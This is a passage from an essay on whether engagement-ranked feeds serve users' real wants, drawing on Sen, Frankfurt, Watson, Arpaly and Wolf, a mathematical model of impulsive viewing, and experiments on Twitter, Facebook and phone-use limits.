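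In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is upset when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which he would have taken. The first boy says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got it. This reply is fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. But his annoyance suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment, even though it would have left him worse off. Anyone who saw only that choice would have thought he preferred the small apple.

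A feed can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a woman reads every post by a friend who is getting divorced, out of loyalty rather than enjoyment. A system that ranks posts by predicted engagement may then show her posts about strangers' divorces, because it treats her loyalty to her friend as an interest in divorce.

An economist might reply that anyone whose choices are consistent can still be described as maximising something. Sen calls this "definitional egoism". It makes every consistent person self-interested by definition, whatever their motives, so it doesn't show whether their choices are good for them.

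Sen's alternative is to let a person have several rankings and then rank those. Suppose that the woman has a free hour in which she could watch comedy, phone her friend or read about a council plan to close the library. She might have these four rankings:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests, leaving out her feelings for others | Comedy | Library | Friend |
| Her welfare, including sympathy | Comedy | Friend | Library |
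| What she actually chooses | Friend | Comedy | Library |
| What she thinks is morally best | Friend | Library | Comedy |

A ranking of rankings, or meta-ranking, puts these rows in order. One simple method is to count the pairs of options that each row reverses from the moral ranking. Her actual choices reverse one pair (comedy and the library), her welfare ranking reverses two, and her narrow interests reverse all three. By this measure, she acts better than she would if she followed her welfare ranking, but falls short of what she thinks best. Sen doesn't insist on any particular method, and he doesn't think meta-rankings have to be moral. They can also express a wish to like vegetarian food more or to enjoy smoking less, which is close to Frankfurt's second-order desires.

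Wants can now be supervised for moral as well as prudential reasons. If the woman asked her feed to follow the moral ranking, it would put the library above the comedy, and she would enjoy the hour less. She might be better off if the feed served her wants at the moment of choice. A platform that made the change without asking her, to help the library's other users, would be interfering with her but not acting paternalistically.

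### What twelve seconds of viewing can mean

Brown uses Frankfurt's ideas to explain what it means to be authentic. One part is volitional alignment, which is acting on desires one endorses. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire. The other part is self-understanding, since she can't follow the desires she endorses until she knows what they are.

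The twelve-second pause described earlier comes from Brown's argument that feeds work against volitional alignment. If the viewer has skipped a video of kind X and stopped on one of kind Y, Brown's six explanations differ in what she would want to see next:

| Why she stopped | What she would want next |
|---|---|
| She enjoys videos like Y | More of Y |
| Y caught her eye, but she likes X just as much | Either |
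| Y caught her eye, but she thinks such videos are a waste of time | X |
| Y caught her eye, but she thinks both kinds are a waste of time | Something else, Z |
| Her spouse was talking and she wasn't watching | The pause gives no clue |
| She watched it because she hated it | No more of Y |

A system that treats the pause as a sign of interest will show her more of Y, which is clearly right only in the first case. Brown connects this to Sen's critique. When we see a smoker light a cigarette, we can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed that he has bought another pack. Sen's remedy was to use other sources of information, including introspection and discussion.

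Brown concludes that current recommenders produce misalignment by design. The list doesn't quite establish this, because if most people who stop on Y enjoy such videos, the feed will often give them what they endorse without measuring it.

Brown also thinks that feeds can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had offered her a "sapphic" playlist. She came to realise that she was bisexual. The recommendations made her ask whether she was, though they didn't settle the question for her. In a case like this, a record of behaviour can draw a person's attention to something her reflection has missed.

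The same process can mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, mainly because of the neighbourhood where she lives. Farah assumes she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her conservative relatives. She needs to know why she is seeing the posts, and more control over her feed wouldn't tell her. Control could even have prevented House's discovery, because House would have been unlikely to ask for a sapphic playlist.

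### Attention that people owe to others

Schuster and Lazar (2024) make a similar point about clickbait in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*. Someone may click on headlines about celebrities or political outrage but prefer not to be the sort of person who does. But Schuster and Lazar are mainly interested in what people owe one another. If you are more likely to open clickbait than your depressed friend's posts about her divorce, a feed that ranks by engagement will favour the clickbait, however much you care about her.

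They argue that we can attend to the wrong things, to the wrong degree, in the wrong manner or for the wrong reasons. A babysitter who watches a child struggling in shallow water only because she fears legal trouble may rescue the child, but something is still wrong with her reasons. So even a feed that always put your friend's posts at the top wouldn't be enough to make you a good friend. If you read her posts only because they are there, you may forget about her when they stop appearing. Or you may read every one because you can't resist the drama of her life, while wishing you were more concerned about what she needs.

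The wish to care more about another person's needs is a second-order desire, so a check based on it would apply your own standard. But Schuster and Lazar also think that people have duties of attention regardless of what they endorse. They suggest that Americans who scrolled indifferently past news of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 failed in a civic duty. On their view, a user who had thought about it and was happy not to follow politics would still have failed in that duty, despite passing Frankfurt's test.

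They also worry that relying on feeds will make people worse at directing their own attention, much as people who always use a map app may get lost without it. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is indirect and correlational. One study they cite found that people who use several media at once are more easily distracted in general, but easily distracted people may be more inclined to do so. Their moral argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because a person can neglect a friend without becoming any worse at paying attention.

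### Why the higher desire should win

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is just another desire. The man's wish not to want the video may come only from his father's teaching that leisure is laziness, and he may wish he could shake off that lesson. This would be a third-order desire, and we could ask about a fourth. Frankfurt's original answer was that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires. Watson called this arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to consider desires of a higher order.

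Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt's improved answer drew a comparison with arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking the total forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once she has no doubt about the answer and expects every further check to agree. Similarly, a person can stop asking about higher-order desires when he is wholehearted, meaning that he has no reservations about the desire and nothing in him resists it. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later accounts end the regress, but doubts that they explain what makes someone a person.

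The comparison explains why it can be reasonable to stop checking, but someone can be certain of a total and still be wrong. Frankfurt agrees that wholehearted people can be mistaken, because they may misunderstand themselves or the things they love. Someone who cares about both worldly success and peace of mind may have to learn what each involves before he can tell which he cares about more. But once he knows all he can about himself and them, Frankfurt says, there is "nothing else to get right".

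This view is hard to apply in practice because few people are wholehearted about their phones. Frankfurt calls people "maddeningly nuanced and equivocal", and to keep his discussion simple he stipulates that the lovers he describes are never ambivalent. Nearly every night, the man on the sofa partly endorses staying up and partly doesn't, so reflection may not settle the matter in exactly the situation where he wanted a check.

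Watson's own view does without levels of desire. He thinks that people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without valuing that action at all. The urge conflicts with her judgement about what is worth doing, whether or not she has any desire about her desires. This better explains why reflection has authority, since a judgement of value can be correct or mistaken in a way that a further desire can't. It also means that reflection is a poor check on wants when the person's values are poor.

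### Huckleberry Finn

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly illustrates that problem in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) with an example from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is theft from the woman who owns him. His conscience torments him, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it, and tells them that the man on his raft is white. Afterwards he thinks he has been weak and done wrong.

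A system that served Huck's considered judgement and blocked his impulses would have sent Jim back into slavery. Arpaly thinks Huck's impulse was more than luck, because during their time on the river he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. He acts on that perception even though it never becomes one of his explicit beliefs, so she gives him moral credit for responding to the right reason without knowing that it is one.

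Frankfurt's later work offers a basis for a reply. He says that someone may think an action is required and then find, at the decisive moment, that he cannot bring himself to do it. He also says that we can't control what we love and often don't know what it is. On this reading, Huck's failure to betray Jim shows what he most deeply cares about, and he was mistaken about himself when his conscience told him to betray Jim. This fits the story well, but it makes reflection much harder to use as a check, because a person's sincere, considered opinion may misrepresent what he cares about, and an impulse may be better evidence.

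The reply also seems to miss why we admire Huck. Another boy might reason that slavery is wrong but, when he meets the two men, be unable to deceive them because he is so deeply attached to his town's customs. He would also be acting on what he most deeply cares about. Huck differs from him because Huck's impulse was a response to Jim's humanity, and nothing about the structure of the boys' desires captures that difference.

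Arpaly's case is about morality, so it doesn't show that reflection is a bad guide to a person's own interests. Huck might well have been better off turning Jim in for a reward. But people can make a similar error about their own interests. A woman who has learned to be ashamed of her attraction to other women may sincerely wish she didn't have it. A check that enforced this second-order desire would help make her live by the prejudice behind her shame.

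### Whether reflection needs a moral standard

A person can also endorse cruelty without any inner conflict. In a 1987 essay, the philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the favourite son of a brutal dictator, who grows up to imprison and torture people on a whim, as his father did. He wants to do these things and is glad that he wants to. He seems to meet every condition for having a free will in Frankfurt's sense, but Wolf denies that he is responsible for what he does, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. She concludes that responsibility requires the ability to recognise moral reasons as well as control over one's desires.

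Moral realists go further and hold that some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them. On their view, a person who overlooks those things when reflecting is mistaken, however wholehearted the reflection. Charles Taylor makes the less demanding claim that authenticity is a moral ideal only if a person's second-order desires relate to values that others share. Brown finds this claim plausible but doesn't rely on it.

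Frankfurt rejects any standard that is independent of what people care about. He argues that something is important only if it makes an important difference, so we can't establish that anything is important without already knowing what is. He thinks this regress can end only in what someone actually cares about. A realist can reply that it could end just as well in the badness of suffering. Frankfurt also denies that any argument convincingly shows that morality must always override everything else in a person's life.

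Frankfurt does set some limits. David Hume remarked that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no logical error, but says that anyone who had it would be crazy, because the rest of us could never bring ourselves to make such a choice. He thinks the same is true of loving death, disability or misery for their own sakes. These limits come from what human beings can't help caring about, so they rule out very little of the cruelty that people actually commit. Frankfurt says that when people are driven by what they care about to destroy what we love, neither side is necessarily mistaken, and the two may have to separate or fight.

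That may describe the disagreement accurately, but it can't be a sufficient rule for deciding which wants to serve. If JoJo asks an assistant to help him choose his next victim, it makes no difference that he has reflected on this want and approves of it. The victim's interests give the assistant's developers a reason to refuse, and they can act on it without settling whether JoJo has made an error. A want that harms other people therefore has to meet a moral standard as well as a reflective one.

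Morality is less help when a desire harms the person who has it. The user with an eating disorder, for example, has thought about dieting videos and still wants them. She wants to be thin and doesn't love illness for its own sake, so Frankfurt's limits don't obviously exclude her desire. He could say that she doesn't yet understand what it will do to her, or that she cares more about her life than she realises, and in many cases he would probably be right. If neither were true, he would have no mistake to correct. Anyone who still thought the videos were bad for her would have to appeal to an account of her well-being that doesn't depend on her agreement.

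## What a system can learn from behaviour alone

Suppose a platform sincerely wants its users' lives to go well. To judge whether a change to its feed has helped them, it has to rely mostly on records of what they clicked on and how long they stayed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of such a platform. The well-meaning party host who refills the bowl of potato chips comes from the same paper. The model leaves out advertising and profit to show that a platform could serve people badly just by misreading their behaviour.

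### A model of one session

The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a video to the deliberate self, for as long as that self is interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the same time, such as sleep.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the deliberate self is still interested.
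- p is the probability that a video appeals so strongly to the impulsive self that the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

At first, the man on the sofa gets something out of the videos. After each one, there is a probability q that he is still interested, which puts him back in the same position. The number of videos he can expect to watch while interested is therefore N = 1 + qN, so N = 1/(1 − q). Each video gives him v, and he gives up W to watch it, so this part of the evening is worth (v − W)/(1 − q).

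Then his interest runs out. If the last video had no pull on him, he puts the phone down. But with probability p he watches another, gets nothing from it, and faces the same risk again. The expected number of these extra videos, M, satisfies M = p(1 + M), so M = p/(1 − p), and each one costs him W. Adding the two parts of the evening gives:

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

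If the expected benefit is below zero, the deliberate self doesn't open the app at all.

Let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no pull (p = 0), he watches 10 videos on average and gains 10. If the platform finds videos with a pull of 0.8, he watches 4 more than he wanted, so the session grows to 14 and his benefit drops to 6. At p = 10/11 he watches 10 extra videos, so the session grows to 20 and his benefit drops to 0. With any more pull than that he would be better off without the app, so he deletes it, even though the platform's figures had improved steadily until then.

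The platform can't predict this from session length alone. Suppose the average session grows from 10 videos to 14. A pull of 0.8 would explain that, but so would better videos that hold his interest for longer. If q rose from 0.9 to about 0.93 and there was no pull, the average session would also last 14 videos, but his benefit would be 14 instead of the 6 he gets with the pull.

It doesn't follow that the platform should get rid of pull. A comedian who is hard to turn off may also be very funny. Suppose that value rises with pull, so that v = 2 + p:

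| Pull (p) | Session length | Benefit if v = 2 | Benefit if v = 2 + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.684 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 14.7 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 0.951 | 29.5 | (has quit) | 0 |

In the last column, his benefit rises with pull until p reaches about 0.68, then falls. His sessions keep getting longer until p is near 0.95, where he gains nothing. A platform that maximised session length would end up there. Removing all pull would also leave him worse off than he could be, with a benefit of 10 instead of 14.7.

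Long sessions can also be a bad sign when impulse plays no part. Someone who wants to fix a tap may have to watch many videos when a few would have done. If v falls to 1.4 and q rises to 0.95, the session doubles to 20 videos but the benefit falls from 10 to 8, with p still at 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the one that benefits the user most, it must have either more pull, or less value per video and longer-lasting interest. They also prove that when nothing on offer has much pull and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best thing a platform can do.

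### Whether the deliberate self is right

The model's most important assumption is that the deliberate self's valuation is the true one. Kleinberg and colleagues state this openly, but the objection to preference purification still applies, because they treat one of two selves as the real person. To a hedonist, it matters whether the man enjoyed the 4 extra videos at p = 0.8. If each gave him half a unit of pleasure, his benefit would be 8 instead of 6. If each gave him more than 1 unit, the pull would have done him good.

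In this model, the deliberate self also knows how strong the pull is and stays away when a visit isn't worth it, so nobody ends up worse off than they would be without the app. The man on the sofa, who expects every night to stop at eleven, underestimates the pull. Suppose v = 2 and the pull is really 0.95, but he believes it is 0.8. He opens the app expecting to gain 6 and on average loses 9 (10 − 19). People like him may not quit when the app harms them, so their continued use is weaker evidence of benefit than Kleinberg and colleagues' equations imply.

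Other simplifications matter less for the argument. Each video is independent of the last, the pull stays the same all evening, and what he watches tonight doesn't affect what he likes tomorrow.

The recommendations that get the most engagement may not benefit users most, even if users have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a user who sees two items on each visit and takes the better one, or neither if she has a better option elsewhere. Popular items are fairly good for everyone, while niche items are very good for a few people and slightly bad for the rest. For example, if one user in ten loves niche items, they are worth 9 on average to that user and −1 to each of the others. When few enough users love niche items, a platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items to anyone.

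This happens because a click counts the same whether the user adores the item or mildly likes it. On the paper's main numbers, people shown two popular items choose one on about 84 per cent of visits. Finding an enthusiast's favourite item can raise her rate only from 84 per cent towards 100, however much she loves it. Besbes and colleagues compare showing two popular items with a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind, then drops the niche items if the user's choices suggest that she isn't an enthusiast. If the platform values each visit at nine-tenths of the one before, the second policy reduces engagement by 1.2 per cent and raises users' benefit by 51 per cent.

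Someone who thinks that people's choices are the final authority can therefore still object to a feed that maximises engagement, because the users in this model always choose correctly from what they see. The result is also a reason to keep using behaviour as evidence, since the better policy learns what it needs from clicks, without asking users any questions, by giving them more varied things to click on. The size of the gain depends on how much the enthusiasts love their niche, which is assumed rather than measured.

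### Twitter and Facebook in 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for people with what those people said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based feed would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then went through both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

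Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations) and more anger (by 0.47) than those in the chronological feed. Users said they wanted the engagement feed's tweets slightly more overall (+0.06), but its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed kept people on the site for longer, but nobody could have told from those figures that users liked its political tweets less.

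Milli and colleagues expected the engagement feed to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test whether people return and that feeling good makes them return. Readers reported more happiness (+0.12), but also more anger (+0.27), sadness and anxiety.

An obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by sorting each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and keeping the top ten. The new selection was less angry than the engagement feed, its tweets had made their readers happier, and fewer of them came from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A hedonist might call these changes an improvement, but someone who counts knowledge as an objective good could reasonably disagree. The simulation had few tweets to choose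 from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so there may not have been many civil ones from the other side.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, had 662 American Facebook users rate friends' posts near the top of their News Feeds. When a user wanted to see two posts equally, the algorithm tended to rank a post by someone of the user's own race about 1.2 places higher than one by someone of another race. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was about 1.1 places. The users' own ratings showed hardly any such favouritism. Ranking by those ratings would therefore have shown users more posts from the other group, whereas on Twitter it showed them fewer.

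Agan and colleagues think the algorithm picked up a bias because people scroll quickly. They found no detectable bias in "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends, and users say they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran a laboratory test. They asked 981 people to choose films recommended by strangers, whose names signalled their race and gender. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the stranger was like them, compared with 3.1 points for people with a countdown clock. A second experiment, on 753 white men, found no clear favouritism at either speed. Even so, an algorithm trained on the men's hurried choices ranked recommendations from people like them 3.3 places higher than the rest, compared with 1.9 places for one trained on their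 unhurried choices.

Milli and colleagues suggest that racial favouritism may be unthinking, while political favouritism is partly something people stand by. If so, a platform can't assume that quick behaviour is a mistake and that people's considered answers will correct it in a predictable direction. It would have to check each topic to find out where the two differ.

Twitter's algorithm has changed since these audits. It predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, and the code that X released in 2026 predicts fifteen. The audits show that a large commercial feed can differ from what its users say they want, but the particular gaps may be different now.

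### Experiments that changed the feed

Both audits compared posts at a single moment. Finding out what a different feed does to people requires changing their feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X, without the company's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a study that *Science* published in 2025. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week in the summer of 2024, it moved those posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

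People who saw fewer of the posts reported less anger than a control group, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and less sadness, by nearly 4. People who saw more of them reported increases of about the same size. Yet time on the site, reposts and likes did not change significantly among the 1,256 participants. A platform that tracked only those measures would have concluded that the change affected nobody, although it altered how people felt while they read. The differences in engagement leaned in the expected direction, so a larger study might find a small effect. The change in mood had disappeared by the final survey.

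Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment. They assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted compassionate or curious posts, and another inserted articles from reliable news outlets. On average, the alternative feeds cut people's time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by about 12, but raised it on X by about 19.

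If X had already tuned its feed to hold people for as long as possible, outsiders shouldn't have been able to increase that time, so even a platform that aims only to maximise time may be missing something. But the results also complicate the case against engagement, because people with the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on social media (−0.038 standard deviations) and the researchers found no effect on well-being. Most of the decline came from two of the five feeds, the one with added news and one that showed people posts challenging their stereotypes of each party. Stray and colleagues designed the feeds mainly to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, and the feeds did so slightly. That can benefit a country even if the feeds are no more pleasant to read. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still had their ordinary feeds on their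 phones.

### Signals that could separate help from pull

Return visits may be a better guide than time spent, because opening an app usually takes more of a decision than staying on it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberate self makes that decision. Suppose people differ in what else they could be doing, so that W is spread evenly between 0 and 2, while v = 2 and q = 0.9 as before. With no pull, everybody uses the app for 10 videos. With a pull of 0.8, sessions last 14 videos, but only 71 per cent of people still think the app worth opening. A platform that measured only session length would count this as a success and miss the loss of users.

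*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) applies the same idea to individuals. It models a user whose visits become more frequent when recommendations are worth more to her than a certain threshold, and less frequent when they are worth less. Good recommendations could then increase her use for ever, so the model adds an interest level that falls with long use.

Engagement ranking does rather well by this test. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from several large platforms. Some of those platforms had kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for years, and these users spent less time on the platform and came back less often. Trapping people once they've arrived would not by itself explain why users with engagement-ranked feeds return more.

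Cunningham and colleagues report that adding measures of quality to a feed often makes people return more, though the gain can take a long time to appear. When Facebook removed some quality measures from a group of users' feeds, mainly penalties for clickbait and for pages built to carry adverts, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, which would have misled them in both cases.

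People may also come back out of habit or because of a notification. Research on wanting without liking gives a reason to worry about this, since the sight of a phone could trigger an urge to open an app that the person no longer enjoys. Kleinberg and colleagues mention videos embedded in other sites, which people start watching without having decided to visit the video platform. A return visit is better evidence if nothing prompted it.

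Platforms can also ask users directly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about particular posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. Few people answer them, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) instead re-ranks the posts in a person's X feed by a chosen value. In its experiment, 141 people tried to pick out the re-ranked feed from an ordinary one. This tests whether people can recognise the value in the feed, but not whether reading it does them any good.

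Surveys can mislead a platform that compares only sessions on the same feed. Suppose the man with v = 2, q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 accurately reports his benefit after every session. Kleinberg and colleagues' results imply that his longer sessions will, on average, be his better ones, because a long session usually means that his interest lasted. The platform might conclude that longer sessions are better for him and leave the feed unchanged, though removing the pull would raise his average benefit from 6 to 10. To detect this, it needs to compare his answers under different feeds.

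It could also ask how much he wanted to watch. If he says 10 videos and the record shows 14, the 4 unwanted ones imply a pull of 0.8. Unwanted viewing is useful to measure, but minimising it is a poor goal because a platform could bring it down to zero by driving everyone away. Also, in the table's last column, the man is best off with a pull of about 0.68, where he still watches about 2 more videos than he meant to.

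A system can detect pull without asking users anything by inserting breaks. Suppose a reminder to stop, as long as a video, randomly fills one slot in ten and has no value, no pull and no effect on the viewer's interest. If the videos have no pull either, he still watches 10 per session, and the reminders only waste a little of his time. If their pull is 0.9, he watches about 14 videos instead of 19, and his benefit rises from 1 to about 4.6. A sharp fall in viewing therefore suggests that impulse was keeping him watching. Conversely, if turning on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science, the gossip probably has more pull.

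Regret is less reliable than it looks, though it seems to be the most direct signal. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) imagine an argument between executives at a company that wants to help people live the lives they really want. The user researcher proposes to minimise the regret people feel when they carefully review what they did. The ethicist replies that they might have regretted the alternative even more, and that people who regret nothing may not know what they missed. She proposes learning from experts or from similar users with more experience of life, which replaces the user's reflection with an outside standard. The libertarian would rather ask people now and then, while they're doing something, whether it's what they most want to be doing. That would identify a viewer who already wishes he could stop, but not one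 who is happy watching at midnight and regrets it in the morning.

Each signal can fail in its own way, so a result would be most informative if several signals agreed. Researchers could randomly assign people to weaker or stronger engagement ranking for a year, with notifications off, and keep track of those who quit. They would record time spent, unprompted visits and how much people had wanted to watch, and would later show them what they had watched and ask whether they would choose it again. If stronger ranking increased use, brought people back unprompted and still had their approval afterwards, it would be hard to argue that the platform was misreading them. If it increased use but reduced both unprompted visits and later approval, the platform would be wrong to treat use as a sign of benefit.

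A mixed result would be harder to interpret. Suppose people used the stronger version more and returned to it unprompted, but disapproved of it when they looked back. That pattern could come from a bad habit or from a harmless pleasure in someone brought up to think that leisure is laziness, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two.

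## Experiments on whether users end up worse off

An experiment on American phone users comes fairly close to such a trial, although it changed how much people used their apps, not the ranking. In 2020 three economists advertised on Facebook and Instagram for adults willing to install an app that recorded their screen time. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarises the study of 1,933 people, who spent about two and a half hours a day on the six apps covered (Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers). Most felt that their phones made their lives better, and 19 per cent felt that they made their lives worse. About 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut down by more than a fifth.

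### Paying people to use their phones less

For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had apparently weakened the habit, so people wanted them less.

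A second treatment let people set a daily time limit on each app. Once they reached a limit, the app closed, and most of them could not reopen it straight away. Nobody paid them to use the feature, but 89 per cent did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16 per cent) over twelve weeks. On average they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which people who were happy with all their own choices would not do.

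The long-run effect is probably larger than 22 minutes, because people who use an app less also come to want it less. The economists estimate that self-control problems (in effect, present bias), once amplified by habit, account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 per cent of the total. Their model is more elaborate, but in a simple calculation 22 minutes would grow to 48 if each minute cut made people want about 0.54 of a minute less later on, since 22/(1 − 0.54) is about 48. The amount varies widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of people to more than 100 for 13 per cent.

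The experiment also tested Becker and Murphy's theory that people plan their habits. The researchers told people about the payments three weeks in advance, so anyone who planned should have started cutting down at once, like a smoker who hears of a coming tax rise. According to the fuller account in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), people cut down in advance only 12 per cent as much as the model predicts for someone who takes full account of the habit, and possibly not at all. Yet they knew about the habit, because when the researchers asked them to predict their use after the payments ended, they predicted the lasting effect quite accurately.

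Participants predicted their own future use fairly accurately. The control group underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent.

All of these estimates treat people's plans as right and their choices in the moment as wrong, since they count as excess whatever people would not have chosen in advance. In the final weeks, 78 per cent of participants still had limits that restricted them, even after many evenings of living with them. This does not settle whether the plans were right, because a change to a limit took effect only the next day, so every decision about a limit was also made in advance. People's later descriptions of their phone use are better evidence. Both treatments left them less likely to report losing sleep over their phones, using them mindlessly or using them for longer than they intended.

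Allcott and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The participants were all adults who had volunteered, and the study took place early in the pandemic, when people were on their phones more than usual. The surveys walked participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and simply offering the feature would probably have achieved less. Short videos have also become much more common since 2020.

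### How people can overuse something and still gain from it

Suppose the man on the sofa watches in half-hour blocks, and the sleep he loses to each one lowers his well-being by 2 units. The first block also adds 8 units, the second 5, the third 3 and the fourth 1. He plans to stop after the third, which would leave him 16 − 6 = 10 units better off than if he had no app. He watches the fourth as well, which reduces his gain to 9. A quarter of his viewing was overuse, but the app still did him far more good than harm. If further blocks added nothing and he kept losing sleep, he would have to watch five more to end up worse off than without the app.

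Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. The excess use is 48 minutes a day, or 16.8 hours over three weeks, so the loss is only about 27 cents per excess hour. On this model, much of the excess use was nearly worth having, like the man's fourth block.

They compare that loss with estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Individual platforms appear to generate from $50 billion to over $300 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States. Even the lowest of those figures, for one platform, is about two and a half times the estimated loss from overusing all six apps. Anyone who thinks social media harms its users on balance has to explain why users value it so highly.

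One explanation is that people may value a platform mainly because everyone else is on it. Imagine a class of thirty students who arrange everything on one app. Each would want $40 to quit alone, because she would miss every party, but each would pay $10 for the whole class to quit together. A survey that asked them one at a time would record a surplus of 30 × $40 = $1,200, although the class would be 30 × $10 = $300 better off without the app. Allcott and colleagues cite a similar finding by Bursztyn and others, in which users' welfare looked positive when the researchers considered each user in isolation but negative once they counted the harm to people who stay off the platform.

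The surplus figures therefore show that individuals would be reluctant to leave the platforms, which matters a great deal if we judge people's interests by their choices. The figures are weaker evidence that people are glad the platforms exist.

### Whether people feel better when they stop

One way to test whether an app makes people worse off is to have them use it less and see whether they feel better. In the 2020 experiment, the group paid to cut down reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. The group with time limits reported an improvement of 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Two other trials had people deactivate their accounts. Four weeks without Facebook raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a similar index by about 0.05.

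These effects are small. An improvement of 0.09 would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Allcott and colleagues point out that this is still 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help or individual therapy. A small average effect can also combine large benefits for some people with none for others. In the 2020 experiment, both treatments did more for people who already wanted to cut down.

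In that experiment, most of the improvement was in concentration and freedom from distraction. The changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant. This matters to a hedonist, who may not care about better concentration unless it makes people's days more enjoyable. It also makes it less likely that the payments, which would have come to roughly $50 per person, had simply cheered people up.

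The results of the deactivation trials are hard to reconcile with the surplus estimates. People want substantial sums to give up a platform, and then feel slightly better when they do. They may be mistaken about how they will feel. Or they may be right and care about other things that a mood survey would not measure, such as following the news or seeing a cousin's wedding photographs. The students' case suggests another possibility, that a person who quits alone in a trial misses out while everyone else stays on the platform. If so, the trials understate what people would gain if they all left together.

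These experiments varied how much people used the apps, so they bear directly on whether people use them too much. They give only indirect evidence on whether an app with a worse ranking would have served users better, and they don't show that better prediction caused the harm.

### Assistants that take the user's side

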